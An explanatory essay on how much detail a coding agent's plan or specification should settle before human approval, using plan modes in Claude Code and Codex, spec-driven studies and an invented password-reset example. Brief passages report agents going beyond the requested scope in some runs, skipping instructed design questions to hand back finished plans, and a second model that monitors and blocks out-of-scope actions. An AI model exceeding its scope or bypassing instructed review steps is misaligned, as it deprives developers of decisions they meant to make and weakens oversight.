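# How detailed a coding agent's plan should be, and which decisions go unreviewed after approval

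## What a plan approval covers and what it leaves to the agent

A coding agent is a large language model that reads, edits and runs software in a repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their history) over many steps with little human input. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a loop in which the model calls a tool to open a file, change one, run a command or run the tests, then reads the result, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way.

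Agents write code faster than people can read it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose output grew from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after agents arrived. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt they had to reread all the code each time the agent fixed something, because it might have changed other places too.

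Many teams therefore move the check earlier. The agent first writes a plan for the change, and it writes the code only after a person approves the plan. A plan is usually much shorter than the code, so it cannot include every choice in the code, and the agent makes the remaining choices alone. Developers and toolmakers disagree about how many choices to leave to the agent.

### From request to approved plan

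Several major coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the repository, may ask the user questions, writes a plan, and waits for approval before editing. Plan mode is meant to let users catch wrong assumptions before the agent acts on them, according to *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which evaluates a plan mode for spreadsheets. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends using it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. A team can get the same pause without a special mode. In one workflow from Microsoft's training unit *Separate planning, reasoning, and execution*, the agent opens a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues discuss before accepting) containing only the plan, and the code follows after reviewers approve.

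In Claude Code, the user enters plan mode by pressing Shift+Tab or typing /plan. Claude explores the code and writes a plan. Anthropic's documentation lists three options the user then has: approve the plan and continue in "auto mode", approve it and check each edit by hand, or keep planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor, or add inline comments to it in the VS Code editor, which shows it as a full document. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the request or touch unfamiliar infrastructure. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so a user who chooses it when approving the plan makes Claude less likely to ask about something the plan missed.

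The programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's plan mode and found that the plan was a Markdown file with no required structure (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, 2025). In its prompt at the time, Anthropic told the model to make the plan "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively", and to include only the approach it recommended, without the alternatives. A plan for any sizeable change is hard to make both concise and detailed enough.

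Saved plans contain mostly instructions for doing the work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) screened 36,710 public repositories and found 85 saved plans, ranging from 116 to 5,227 words with a mean of 876. Implementation steps appeared in 54 of them, files and locations in 46, and tests in 40. Only 21 had a section on design constraints and decisions. One repository supplied 66 of the 85 plans, nearly all from the same developer, so the proportions may reflect one person's habits.

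Two published plan templates have no heading for choices that remain open. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes its plans under seven headings: goal, context, files to modify, new files, steps, verification criteria and risks. The sample plan in Anthropic's course lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* has four: files that change, order of work, risks and proof. In contrast, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists "human decisions still outstanding" among the things a plan needs before approval.

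In spec-driven development, the developer and agent produce a specification (spec), a plan and a task list to guide the agent before it writes any code. A spec sets out what the software must do and sometimes how to build it. GitHub's toolkit for this, Spec Kit, has a command for each stage (GitHub, *Spec-driven development with AI*, 2025). The developer types /specify with a short account of what to build and why, and the agent expands it into a full spec. With /plan, the developer adds technical direction and the agent writes an implementation plan. The /tasks command breaks the spec and plan into a list of tasks for the agent to work through. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) adds a final phase in which tests and people check the code against the spec, and calls for human review at every stage.

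The staging rests on a distinction between requirement detail, which is what the software must do, and implementation detail, which is how to build it, including files, classes, libraries and data structures. Acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished software must meet, count as requirements. In practice people mix the two kinds of detail, and class names and file paths can make up much of a long spec. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, had a language model classify 1,000 specs from active public projects and estimated that 77.6% contain implementation detail, even though users of the two most common tools are instructed to leave it out.

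### Open, unreviewed and consequential decisions

A plan's level of detail is how many of the choices required for a change are settled in the approved document. The agent makes the remaining choices, called open decisions, during implementation. If a necessary piece is missing, a conventional programming tool such as a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, stops with an error. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out that a coding agent instead infers what the person probably meant and continues.

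Piskala illustrates this with the request "Add photo sharing to my app", which leaves the agent to guess the file formats, permissions, size limits, storage and compression. His improved version is a four-sentence spec: JPEG or PNG files up to 10 MB, storage in a named cloud service, deletion only by the uploader, and resizing to 1,024 pixels. He considers this enough for the agent to match the developer's intent. Yet the spec doesn't specify who may see a photo, arguably the main question for a sharing feature, and such an omission is easy to miss in a document that reads well.

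An unreviewed decision is a choice that no person considered before the agent wrote the code. This can happen because the plan omits the choice, or because the approver doesn't read that part of the plan or reads it without thinking about it. In either case, the approval looks the same as one given after a careful reading. At Claude Code's approval prompt, a single Shift+Tab accepts a plan of any length.

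There is some evidence that people approve things they have not examined. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 61% of those who carefully checked all or most of the agent's code said they frequently approved some kind of action without looking at it closely. The survey covered individual actions, not plans, but Agarwal and colleagues heard something similar about specs, which most of the tool users they interviewed read only partially or handed to other agents to review.

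The agent usually drafts the plan too, so a choice appearing in it doesn't show that a person made it. Dexter Horthy, whose company HumanLayer builds tools for working with coding agents, describes an example in The Humans in the Loop's *Making AI Agents Mainstream with Dexter Horthy*. A planning prompt with more than 85 instructions told the agent to present design options and get feedback before writing the plan. For about half of users, the agent skipped those steps and returned a finished plan with every decision already made.

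(An agent can also depart from what an approved plan does contain, but that is a failure to follow the plan and a different problem from its level of detail.)

Most decisions that a plan leaves open, such as the name of a local variable, are too minor to need approval. A consequential decision is one that a responsible person would have wanted to make themselves, because it affects security, data, users, cost or later changes. Which decisions qualify depends on the project and the person, and two experienced developers could disagree.

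### An invented example: password reset by email

Suppose a small company sells a web booking application. Customers sign up with an email address and a password, and the application already emails them receipts. Some customers work for firms that use single sign-on, so they log in through their employer's system. A developer tells a coding agent, "Add password reset by email."

The usual design is a link containing a token, a long random string which shows that whoever opens the link received the email. To build it, somebody has to make at least the twelve decisions in the table below. The request settles none of them. In plan mode the agent might return a one-page plan that reads, in condensed form:

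> Add a "Forgot password?" link to the sign-in page, an endpoint to request a reset link, and an endpoint to set the new password. Create a table for reset tokens. Reset links last one hour and work once. Send them through the provider that already delivers receipts. Check new passwords against the sign-up rules. Test a valid link, an expired link and a used link.

This plan is clear, and a developer could approve it in a minute. It settles five of the twelve decisions. A full specification could settle all twelve, but it would be several pages long.

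| Decision | One-page plan | Full specification | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a link lasts | One hour | One hour | Yes |
| Whether a link works only once | Once | Once | Yes |
| Whether to store the token hashed | Open | Hashed | Yes |
| Reply to an unknown address | Open | Same message and timing as for a known one | Yes |
| Limits on requests | Open | Three an hour per account | Yes |
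| Ending the user's other sessions | Open | End them all | Yes |
| Password rules | Sign-up rules | Sign-up rules | No |
| Email provider | Existing one | Existing one | Yes |
| New table or new columns | New table | New table | No |
| What the server logs | Open | Time and account, never the token | Yes |
| Accounts with single sign-on | Open | No reset; the email points to the employer's login | Yes |
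| Whether a new link cancels the old one | Open | Cancels it | Yes |

Most of these are security decisions. If the site responds "no such account" to an unknown address, a stranger can try addresses one by one and learn who the customers are. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, therefore advises using the same message and response time whether or not the account exists. Without request limits, OWASP warns, an attacker could flood a person's inbox with thousands of reset emails an hour. Hashing means storing only a scrambled form of the token that nobody can practically turn back into the original. If the application skips it, anyone who obtains a copy of the database can use the live links to take over accounts. Logs carry a similar risk, and Boot.dev, an online programming school, lists them among the places where tokens leak. Making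 links single-use and short-lived limits what someone can do with a stolen one. If a new link does not cancel the old one, anyone who has the earlier email can still reset the password after the owner thinks the problem is resolved.

The published advice leaves some points to judgement. The Copenhagen Book, a free guide to building sign-in systems, recommends keeping reset links valid for around an hour and 24 hours at most, while Boot.dev suggests minutes. The Copenhagen Book also recommends ending all of a user's sessions after a reset, while OWASP also accepts asking the user whether to end them. The right choices depend on who the customers are and how quickly they read their email.

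Two decisions depend on facts about the company. A new email provider would mean another bill and another firm holding customers' addresses. The other decision concerns single sign-on. An employer that requires its staff to use its own login system would not expect the application to let them bypass it by setting a separate password. The agent will not learn from a security guide what the company promised those employers. This decision also interacts with the reply to unknown addresses, because a web page that says an account uses single sign-on reveals that the account exists. The explanation therefore has to go in the email.

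A busy person could reasonably skip the two remaining decisions. The first is which password rules the reset page applies. The application already has rules, and OWASP asks only that the reset page match them. In an application with no rules yet, this choice would matter. The second is whether to store the tokens in a new table or in new columns of the user table. A developer can easily change this later, but it affects whether a new link cancels an older one. Columns in the user table would normally hold one token per user, so a second link overwrites the first and cancels it. In a separate table, both links stay valid unless the agent writes code to cancel the older one, and somebody who approves "create a table" has no particular reason to think of that.

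The one-page plan settles five decisions, two of them inconsequential, and leaves seven open, all of them consequential. The proportions are made up, but they show why counting settled decisions is a poor way to judge a plan. The agent may still get the open decisions right. Guidance on password resets is public, so a good agent may well hash the token and limit the requests without being asked. It is less likely to guess right about single sign-on.

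A person who reads the whole one-page plan considers five decisions and leaves seven unreviewed, while a person who skims the full specification and takes in four of its twelve leaves eight unreviewed, even though the document settles them all. Under these assumptions, the specification leaves fewer decisions unreviewed only if the reader considers at least six. Even if nobody reads it, the specification records the choices so that someone can find them later.

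A "full" specification is also full only in that it settles all twelve decisions in the table. It still leaves the agent to decide other questions that OWASP raises, such as whether to log the user in automatically after the reset (OWASP advises against this) and whether to send an email confirming the change.

### Four views on the level of detail

One view is that the plan should be decision-complete, leaving the implementer no choices to make. This is the standard in OpenAI's planning instructions for Codex, as they appear in *plan prompt (#9975)*. A second view is that the plan should be short, fixing the outcomes and constraints and leaving the rest to the agent. Monperrus (2026) took a similar approach in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, having Claude Code build another coding agent from a 926-word specification. Some developers prefer a third approach, in which they agree on the design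 with the agent before it writes a detailed plan and spend their reading time on the code. A fourth view is that the agent should ask about the decisions that need a person and record the ones it makes itself.

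## The case for plans that leave no decision open

One argument for a decision-complete plan is that the agent guesses at whatever is missing, and the finished code doesn't show which choices were guesses and which came from the developer. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, and one of them complained that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Another practitioner's team had specified only the database for a piece of work, so the agent made the program's data structures a near copy of the database.

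A few lines about scope can reduce how often a coding agent goes beyond what was requested. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues that ran Claude Code, with the model GLM-4.6, on 76 pairs of harmless tasks. When the prompt ended with a block stating what the agent was authorised to do and what was out of scope, the agent never went beyond the request. Without the block, it did so in 17.1% of runs. The effect is large for so little text, but the pilot covered only one model and one kind of gap, the limits of the task.

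Choices are also easier to change before the agent has built on them. JetBrains, which makes the coding agent Junie, tells users that adjusting a plan is much faster than reverting code. Anthropic says that without a written plan, reviewers first see the change as a finished diff (the list of changed lines), and by then rework is slow. Both companies sell planning features, so they have a reason to say this. But a practitioner in the EPIC interviews also recalled having to redo big subsystems completely, and said that stating the constraints explicitly prevents this.

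In the password-reset example, adding the line "no reset for accounts with single sign-on" to a plan takes a minute. If the company notices the problem a month after release, some customers' staff will already have passwords that let them bypass their employer's login. The company then has to find those accounts, remove the passwords and explain itself to the employers.

Finally, as Claudino and colleagues point out, the specification is the one thing a person can review before any code exists. Omissions are also easier to catch there than in code. If the agent has put no limit on reset requests, a reviewer reading the code has to notice that the limit is missing. If the specification sets a limit of three an hour per account, the reviewer only has to decide whether that is right.

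### How Codex writes a decision-complete plan

OpenAI built this standard into Codex. OpenAI's *plan prompt*, a January 2026 revision of the instructions Codex receives in plan mode, changed "should" to "must" in the requirement that a plan be decision complete. Another engineer or agent has to be able to start work from the plan right away.

Codex works towards this in three phases. In the first, it explores the repository. It can read and search files and run tests, but it can't edit tracked files. OpenAI wants it to resolve as many unknowns as possible this way, instead of asking the user questions that the code can answer, such as where a data structure is defined.

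Codex then asks the user questions until it can state the goal, success criteria, audience, scope, constraints and the user's main preferences. It must ask about any remaining high-impact ambiguity before planning.

Once the intent is stable, Codex asks how to build the change, including the approach, interfaces, data flow, edge cases, failure handling, testing, and release. It should ask only when the answer would materially change the plan, confirm an important assumption, or supply something it can't find by exploring. In the January revision, the final plan had to contain exact file paths, exact names and signatures for functions and types, step-by-step edits, test commands, and acceptance criteria.

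Under these instructions, an agent planning the password reset should find the company's email provider and sign-up password rules without help. It should ask about single sign-on, which it can't determine from the repository. For a question like this, OpenAI tells Codex to offer two to four options and recommend one. If the developer doesn't answer, Codex goes ahead with its recommendation and records it in the plan as an assumption.

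A plan can be decision complete, meaning that it leaves the implementer nothing to decide, and still contain many decisions that no person has reviewed, because it can include assumed defaults. An implementer who reads "single sign-on accounts can also reset their passwords (assumed)" has nothing left to decide on that point, but no person has decided it either unless the approver reads the line and thinks about it.

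The earlier wording let Codex finish only when the remaining unknowns were low-impact and the plan listed them as assumptions. OpenAI replaced that sentence with the stricter-sounding rule that the plan must leave no decisions to the implementer, but kept the list of assumptions. As a result, it is unclear what Codex should do when a user ignores an important question, because one rule requires it to keep asking and another requires it to use the default.

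Another problem with a long plan is that a user who dislikes its whole direction finds out only after the agent has written it. In *plan mode: add TL;DR checkpoint and client behavior note* (2026), Nick Baumann of OpenAI described a checkpoint to prevent this. After settling the user's intent, Codex would show a summary of three to five bullets and draft the full plan only once the user had approved them. But the accompanying edit to the instructions put the bullets inside the final plan, without a checkpoint before it. The edit also required Codex to explore before asking its first question. A summary inside the plan can help a reader navigate a long document, but it comes too late to stop the agent from writing the wrong plan. It may also be the only part that a hurried approver reads.

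About ninety minutes later, on 30 January, Ibrahim loosened the format in *Plan mode prompt* (2026). Codex no longer had to give exact file paths and names or a fixed number of bullets. The plan now needed a summary, the important changes to signatures and types, test cases, and the assumptions, and it had to be "human and agent digestible". Ibrahim kept the decision-complete standard, so Codex still had to settle every decision while writing down only the important changes. Doing both is hard, as is following Anthropic's instruction to be both concise and detailed.

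In another edit that day, Ibrahim limited Codex to two kinds of turn in plan mode, a set of questions or the final plan. The user therefore sees each of the agent's choices either as a question or somewhere in the plan, so it matters which choices the agent asks about.

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* suggests plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe, rather than for every task. It notes that Codex often gets strong results from an imperfect prompt. For ordinary prompts, it recommends including the goal, relevant context, constraints, and what must be true before the task is complete.

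### What a complete specification contains

A rule against open decisions doesn't help a developer notice which ones are open. Templates help only a little, because a developer can fill in every heading and still leave an assumption unstated. Claudino and colleagues therefore collected the practices that good specifications share into a framework called EPIC (Expressive, Precise, Interpretable, Compartmentalized).

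They drew ten dimensions of quality from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for software requirements, and from the documentation of nine tools for spec-driven development. Seven come from the standard, including whether requirements are unambiguous, verifiable and complete. The other three concern what plans and task lists add, and one of these is whether the documents keep requirement detail separate from implementation detail.

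The researchers then studied how real projects achieve these qualities. They searched GitHub, found 850 candidate repositories, and kept 114 that contained specifications for guiding an agent. Two researchers scored the repositories from 0 to 3 on each of the ten dimensions. They both scored the first 36 and agreed exactly on about four ratings in five. They then studied the top-scoring fifth of the repositories for each dimension, labelled 5,675 passages in total, and sorted the labels into 40 practices. Thirty blog posts, guides and other practitioner sources added no new practice, and a majority of the 15 people interviewed endorsed every one of the 40.

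Many of the practices are simple, such as setting measurable limits. A network-monitoring project required query results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices", where a vaguer specification might have asked for fast queries. Another practice is to state what a feature does not do. One project specified that its feature would not capture screenshots. In the password-reset example, a plan following the first practice would replace "limit reset requests" with "three an hour per account", and one following the second would say that the feature excludes accounts with single sign-on.

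A third practice is to mark unresolved decisions with a tag such as "NEEDS CLARIFICATION". Nine of the 15 practitioners strongly agreed with it. A document with such a tag isn't decision-complete in the strict sense, but a team can use the tags while drafting and clear them before the agent starts work. That would be safer than letting the agent fill each gap with a default, because the tag shows the approver where a decision is still needed.

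Projects with higher-scoring specifications also tended to have better code. In the top third, 11.8% of commits (saved sets of changes) were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third, and the code was about 15% less complex. Vulnerabilities were about half as common in the top third, but their frequency had no statistically significant correlation with the score across all the projects. An automated scanner found nearly the same density of bugs in both groups.

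These figures are weak evidence that better specifications cause better code. The correlations are all small, around 0.2 or below. The top third had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, and larger teams may both write better specifications and have more people checking the code. Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as a source of hypotheses. The scores also measure how clear and complete a specification is within its stated scope, not how many choices it settles, so a short specification with precise limits could score well.

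Not all interview participants thought more explicit specifications were worth the effort. One saw little need for quantified requirements because "now the AI figures this out". Another expected agents to ask what to do when something fails, and doubted that anybody would read all the material agents generate to link requirements to code. Claudino and colleagues reply that how well agents notice missing information depends on the model and its instructions. They also point out that a developer needs stated outcomes to check an agent's claim that it has finished. This second reason would hold even if agents guessed the missing information correctly.

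### A large change with no human code review

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, relied so heavily on a specification that nobody reviewed the code. His program, a coding agent that runs as an extension for the VS Code editor, had 717,725 lines of code in 3,648 files, and he maintains it alone.

The program was written on the assumption that the panel showing a request would stay open until the agent finished, so closing the panel ended the request. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel while the agent kept working, then reopen it and find the live output with nothing lost or repeated. This is difficult because a reopened panel has to start up, replay what the agent has already produced and receive new text, all at once. No existing test covered the new behaviour. Abenhaïm thought a change like this would normally require rewriting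 the affected parts from scratch.

His request described the problem and the result he wanted in plain language, and specified precisely what users would see. For example, a stop button should appear only while the panel was closed and the process was still running, and should be disabled after one click. He left the types, modules and communication between processes to the agent, which ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

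The agent wrote a specification covering 110 files. Abenhaïm then had it repeatedly compare the specification with the existing code, report the mistakes and rewrite the document, using a new session each time. The 14 cycles took 35 minutes each on average and produced about 85 corrections, though he estimated the number for five cycles because of a data problem. He froze the specification when the last cycle found nothing to correct. By then it was 55 pages long and covered 160 files.

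When Abenhaïm asked for the code, the agent at first declined, saying that a partial change would leave the repository in an inconsistent state. It proposed ten steps, he asked for three, and it completed them in about two hours and twenty minutes. Another session fixed the remaining compilation and test errors in under an hour.

The agent then compared the code with the frozen specification in 17 cycles and made 116 corrections. The number of corrections per cycle did not fall steadily. It was 21 in the fourth cycle, and it rose to ten in the fifteenth after three consecutive cycles with only four each. Abenhaïm stopped when the agent found no defects in two consecutive cycles. In all, the agent had corrected 201 defects before anyone ran the program.

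The finished change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430 in model use. It worked the first time Abenhaïm ran it, the existing tests still passed, and he saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions.

The result is striking, but it is a single case, and Abenhaïm's company makes the agent he used. He did not try the same change with a shorter specification, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the detail and how much from the 31 rounds of checking. The same model also wrote the specification, wrote the code and looked for the defects. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of defect, all 31 rounds could have missed it.

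The case does show that a long specification can be far from complete. The first draft needed about 85 corrections, and the change touched 29 more files than the frozen version listed. Abdo and Brom saw something similar in their own projects, where a second agent checked each planning document against a fixed list of defects. On first review, it reported that 15 of 20 documents had at least one defect serious enough to block the work. A developer who approves an agent's first detailed draft is probably approving significant mistakes.

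The case gives weaker support to the idea that a complete document gets a person to consider the decisions in it. In Abenhaïm's protocol, the operator only skims the specification, so most of the choices in its 55 pages probably went unreviewed. The decisions that were clearly his concerned the scope of the change and what users would see, and many were already in his original request. He revised one interface decision after release, which required changing one source file and its tests. Other choices came from the agent's standing instructions, which run to about 250,000 characters and contain hundreds of rules based on earlier failures.

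Abdo and Brom designed their workflow to involve the user more. It starts with an interview in which the agent asks one question per message, then records a decision, the alternatives the user rejected and the consequences. The user must then approve the specification, the plan and the task list in turn before the agent writes any code. This gives the user several chances to catch a bad choice but requires them to approve four documents. They tried the workflow on nine pieces of their own work and completed every planned task in five.

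### Is a sufficiently detailed specification just code?

Gabriella Gonzalez raises the best-known objection to this view in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on her blog Haskell for all. She argues that a document precise enough for an agent to reliably build working software from it has to become code or something very close to it. Writing the document would then take as much precision as writing the program, and would save no work.

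Her main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for managing coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invited people to have an agent build it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code. It lists database fields with their types, gives the exact formula for the delay before a retry, and includes a start-up procedure in pseudocode. It is also about one sixth as long as the implementation OpenAI supplied.

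Even this did not produce a reliable result. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, and the program had several bugs. After she had Claude fix them, the program still made no progress on the simple test task of creating an empty repository. She adds that most programs that read YAML, a widely used data format, don't fully follow its specification, even though the specification is extremely detailed and comes with a set of conformance tests.

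Gonzalez also doubts that writing a specification makes people think harder. Specifications used to encourage careful thought because people wrote them slowly, before the rush of coding began. A team that adopts them to deliver faster will rush the writing too. She thinks Symphony's specification reads as if an agent wrote it, with many sentences that look like requirements but no sense of the larger purpose.

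Hillel Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* disputes the claim that a specification with enough detail is code. A specification describes a set of possible programs, and code is one program in that set. Adding detail to the specification makes the set smaller. Wayne calls a specification sufficient when the person who wrote it would be satisfied with any reasonable program in the set.

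He illustrates this with a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. A phone app, a website or a command-line program would all fit the request, and the person asking would probably reject most of them. If they ask for a text box on a website, many choices are still open, such as which web framework to use and whether to multiply by 1.6 or 1.609. But if they would be happy with any of the results, the specification is good enough, even though it is far from being code.

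This is a good answer to the claim that a useful specification must turn into code. But it doesn't defend decision-complete plans, because a sufficient specification can leave many decisions open. For a time OpenAI required exact function names and file paths, which go well beyond what most people need to be satisfied. Gonzalez's objection applies more strongly as a plan gets closer to settling every decision.

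Supporters of detailed plans have a better reply to Gonzalez's point about effort. She assumes that people write the specification, but in plan mode the agent writes it and the person only has to read it. A document one sixth as long as the code saves a reader effort, even if parts of it look like code. Her failed build was also a single attempt, without the repeated checking that Abenhaïm used. That checking took him most of three days, though, so it would be hard to justify for a small change.

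One weakness of Wayne's test is that people can be satisfied with a program because they don't know what is wrong with it. A developer who tries the new password reset and sees it work will probably be happy, whether or not the agent hashed the tokens. The test works well for choices people can see in the finished product. For other choices, somebody has to know there was a choice to make, and a plan that records it at least gives them a chance to find out.

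## The case for short plans that fix outcomes and constraints

People who favour short plans want the developer to decide what must be true of the finished software and how to check it, and the agent to decide how to build it. They argue for this split because the developer knows what the company has promised its customers, and the agent learns most about the code while changing it, after the developer has approved the plan. A plan that names files, functions and data structures commits the agent to them before it has found out whether they fit.

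In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar warns that Claude will follow overly specific instructions even when a change of direction would be better, and that with overly vague instructions it falls back on industry practice that may not suit the task. More planning doesn't reliably solve this. Even Abenhaïm's repeatedly corrected specification omitted some of the files that the change touched.

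Long plans also go out of date. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends deleting most of the build plan once the code and tests exist, and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons and safety constraints. Otherwise the project has two specifications, and agents often try to obey both.

### Rebuilding a coding agent from 926 words

To test how much an agent can build from a short document, Monperrus had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent. It covered command-line options, the connection to a model, conversation, tool and error handling, and the loop in which the agent calls tools and reads the results. He gave it to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, with the prompt "implement the spec in a single python file". The program worked without manual edits. He then gave this new agent the same specification and prompt, and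 it wrote another working agent. He checked both programs against the specification by hand.

Monperrus concludes that a team should keep and review the specification, and treat the code as something an agent can regenerate at any time. He suggests limiting a specification to 1,500 words or 15 minutes of reading. It should describe what the program does and leave out how, so a sentence that names a library or a data structure is probably too low-level. Most real specifications break this rule. The specification should also cover every behaviour, so the developer goes through the generated code and checks whether it describes each tool call and error condition.

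The experiment shows that a short specification can be enough, but Monperrus didn't compare it with a longer one. He also cites Attractor, a project with a specification of about 34,900 words, as evidence that long specifications can work. His own task suited a short specification because the program had no existing code to fit into and no customers to harm, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. He adds that older and smaller models fail at the task.

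Monperrus advises treating any behaviour the specification leaves out as "intentionally undefined", so the agent can decide it differently each time it regenerates the code. That is harmless for a variable name, but one version of the password reset might hash its tokens and the next might not, and both would satisfy the specification.

### Giving the specification to two implementers

Monperrus proposes finding ambiguities by giving the specification to two engineers, or to two independent language models, and comparing the programs they write. If the programs differ in externally visible behaviour, such as their commands or output format, the specification allowed both versions and its author has to choose between them. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification. With coding agents, producing a second version takes little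 effort.

This test would probably find several decisions that the one-page plan for the password reset leaves open. One program might respond "no such account" to an unknown address, while the other shows the same message to everyone. A tester would notice the difference by entering an unknown address in both. A tester could also request two links and open the older one to learn whether the new link cancels it.

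The test would not show whether the program hashes its tokens or what the server logs, because neither changes what appears on the website. Monperrus, in *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, counts two programs as equivalent if they pass the same tests against the specification. By that definition, a safe version that hashes its tokens and an unsafe one that doesn't are equivalent, unless the specification includes a requirement about stored tokens.

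The test also misses any decision that both implementers get wrong in the same way. For example, the request doesn't mention single sign-on, so both might let customers who use it set a password. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, warn that agents working separately can still share training data, a base model and missing assumptions. Using models from different companies removes only some of this overlap.

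A developer can make a hidden choice testable by writing down its consequence as a requirement. Monperrus would leave out "Store the tokens hashed" as an implementation detail, but the developer can instead require that nobody with a copy of the database can reset a password. A test can then copy a stored value into a reset link and confirm that the link fails.

### How much detail is enough

Wang and Liu describe a path from a request in ordinary language, through clarification and a structured specification, to constraints that a computer can check and finally a formal specification. The right amount of detail, which they call the minimum sufficient specification, is the earliest point on that path that is good enough for the task and its risks. If a team stops too early, agents interpret the request differently, and people spend time on questions and rework. Past that point, the team has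 more specification to write and maintain, and the agent has more text to process.

If this is right, total cost first falls and then rises as a team adds detail. Wang and Liu draw such a curve as a hypothesis. They have not measured its shape, and they leave open whether it has a low point. O'Reilly's essay, also without measurements, puts the lowest cost at a middle level of detail for most work with agents. It recommends more detail for routine work that is easy to test, such as connecting two services, and less for exploratory work. Pipelines in which agents pass work to one another need more detail because each agent builds on the previous one's misunderstandings.

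On the curve, detail is a single quantity, but lines of equal length can differ greatly in value. A line about single sign-on could save the company weeks of repair, while a line naming the token table saves almost nothing.

Wang and Liu's four factors are more useful here, because a developer can apply them to one decision at a time. They suggest that the rigour a change requires depends mainly on ambiguity, impact, irreversibility and verifiability. For the password reset, the factors might work out like this:

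| Decision | Ambiguity | Impact of a bad choice | Can the company undo it? | Can a tester see it on the website? | Include in the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with single sign-on | High | High | Only by finding and removing passwords | Yes, with a suitable account | Yes |
| Whether to store the token hashed | Low | High | Not after a theft | No | Yes |
| What the server logs | Medium | High | Not if someone has copied the logs | No | Yes |
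| Reply to an unknown address | Medium | Medium | Not for addresses already revealed | Yes | Yes |
| Ending the user's other sessions | Medium | High | Not if an intruder has used one | Yes | Yes |
| Password rules | Low | Low | Yes | Yes | No |
| New table or new columns | High | Low | Yes | No | No |

Ambiguity alone is a poor reason to add a line to the plan. The agent could reasonably choose either a new table or new columns, but the choice matters little as long as the plan says that a new link cancels the old one. Token storage deserves a line even though security guides agree on the answer and the agent will probably get it right, because a mistake would be serious and hard to notice.

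A short plan that follows these factors could read:

> A customer who has forgotten their password can set a new one through a link sent to their email address. Only the latest link works, and it works only once, for one hour. Nobody can use the reset page to find out who has an account. A copy of the database or the logs is not enough to reset a password. An account receives at most three reset emails an hour. A reset ends all the user's sessions. Accounts with single sign-on get an email pointing to the employer's login instead of a reset link. No new outside company receives customer data. Write a test for each of these points. Ask before changing any other part of sign-in.

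This plan settles all ten consequential decisions from the earlier table in about 110 words, while the one-page plan settled three. The short plan leaves out the endpoints, the database table and the password rules because the agent can work them out from the code.

Wang and Liu also match the amount of checking to the risk. For a small change that is easy to reverse, they would accept an ordinary test, a command that reproduces the result and a record of how the agent made the change. For authorisation logic, which controls who may do what, they suggest independent verification and tests that try many generated inputs. A password reset lets people into accounts, so it arguably belongs in that group. A developer who approves a short plan for one would still need to arrange substantial checking afterwards.

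### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

Both companies now advise developers to prescribe less of the process. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises them to describe the outcome, success criteria and constraints, and to avoid step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". OpenAI explains that older prompts often specified too much because earlier models needed help staying on track. With newer models, extra instructions can narrow the search for a solution or make answers mechanical. OpenAI recommends using "always" and "never" only for rules that must hold in every case.

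OpenAI kept this approach for the next model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, developers often don't need to prescribe every step, but should still provide domain context, hard constraints, approval boundaries and success criteria. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional and tells developers to run their own tests.

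OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting instructions can make GPT-6 Astra stop early. The model follows instructions more closely than its predecessors, including those in files the developer may have forgotten, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends checking those files. An old implementation rule that an earlier model ignored could now affect the result.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly warns that skills (reusable instruction files) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. It suggests giving a brief instruction where developers used to list every case, along with clear boundaries and the reason for the request. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports that it removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on its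 coding evaluations. For example, it replaced strict rules about code comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

This supports leaving the method to the agent, but it is weaker evidence for short plans. The measurements were of system prompts, which apply to every task and had accumulated repeated and conflicting instructions. A plan covers one change, and a line about single sign-on is specific to that change and not repeated. Anthropic also makes an exception for "highly important areas", where it accepts tighter constraints on skills.

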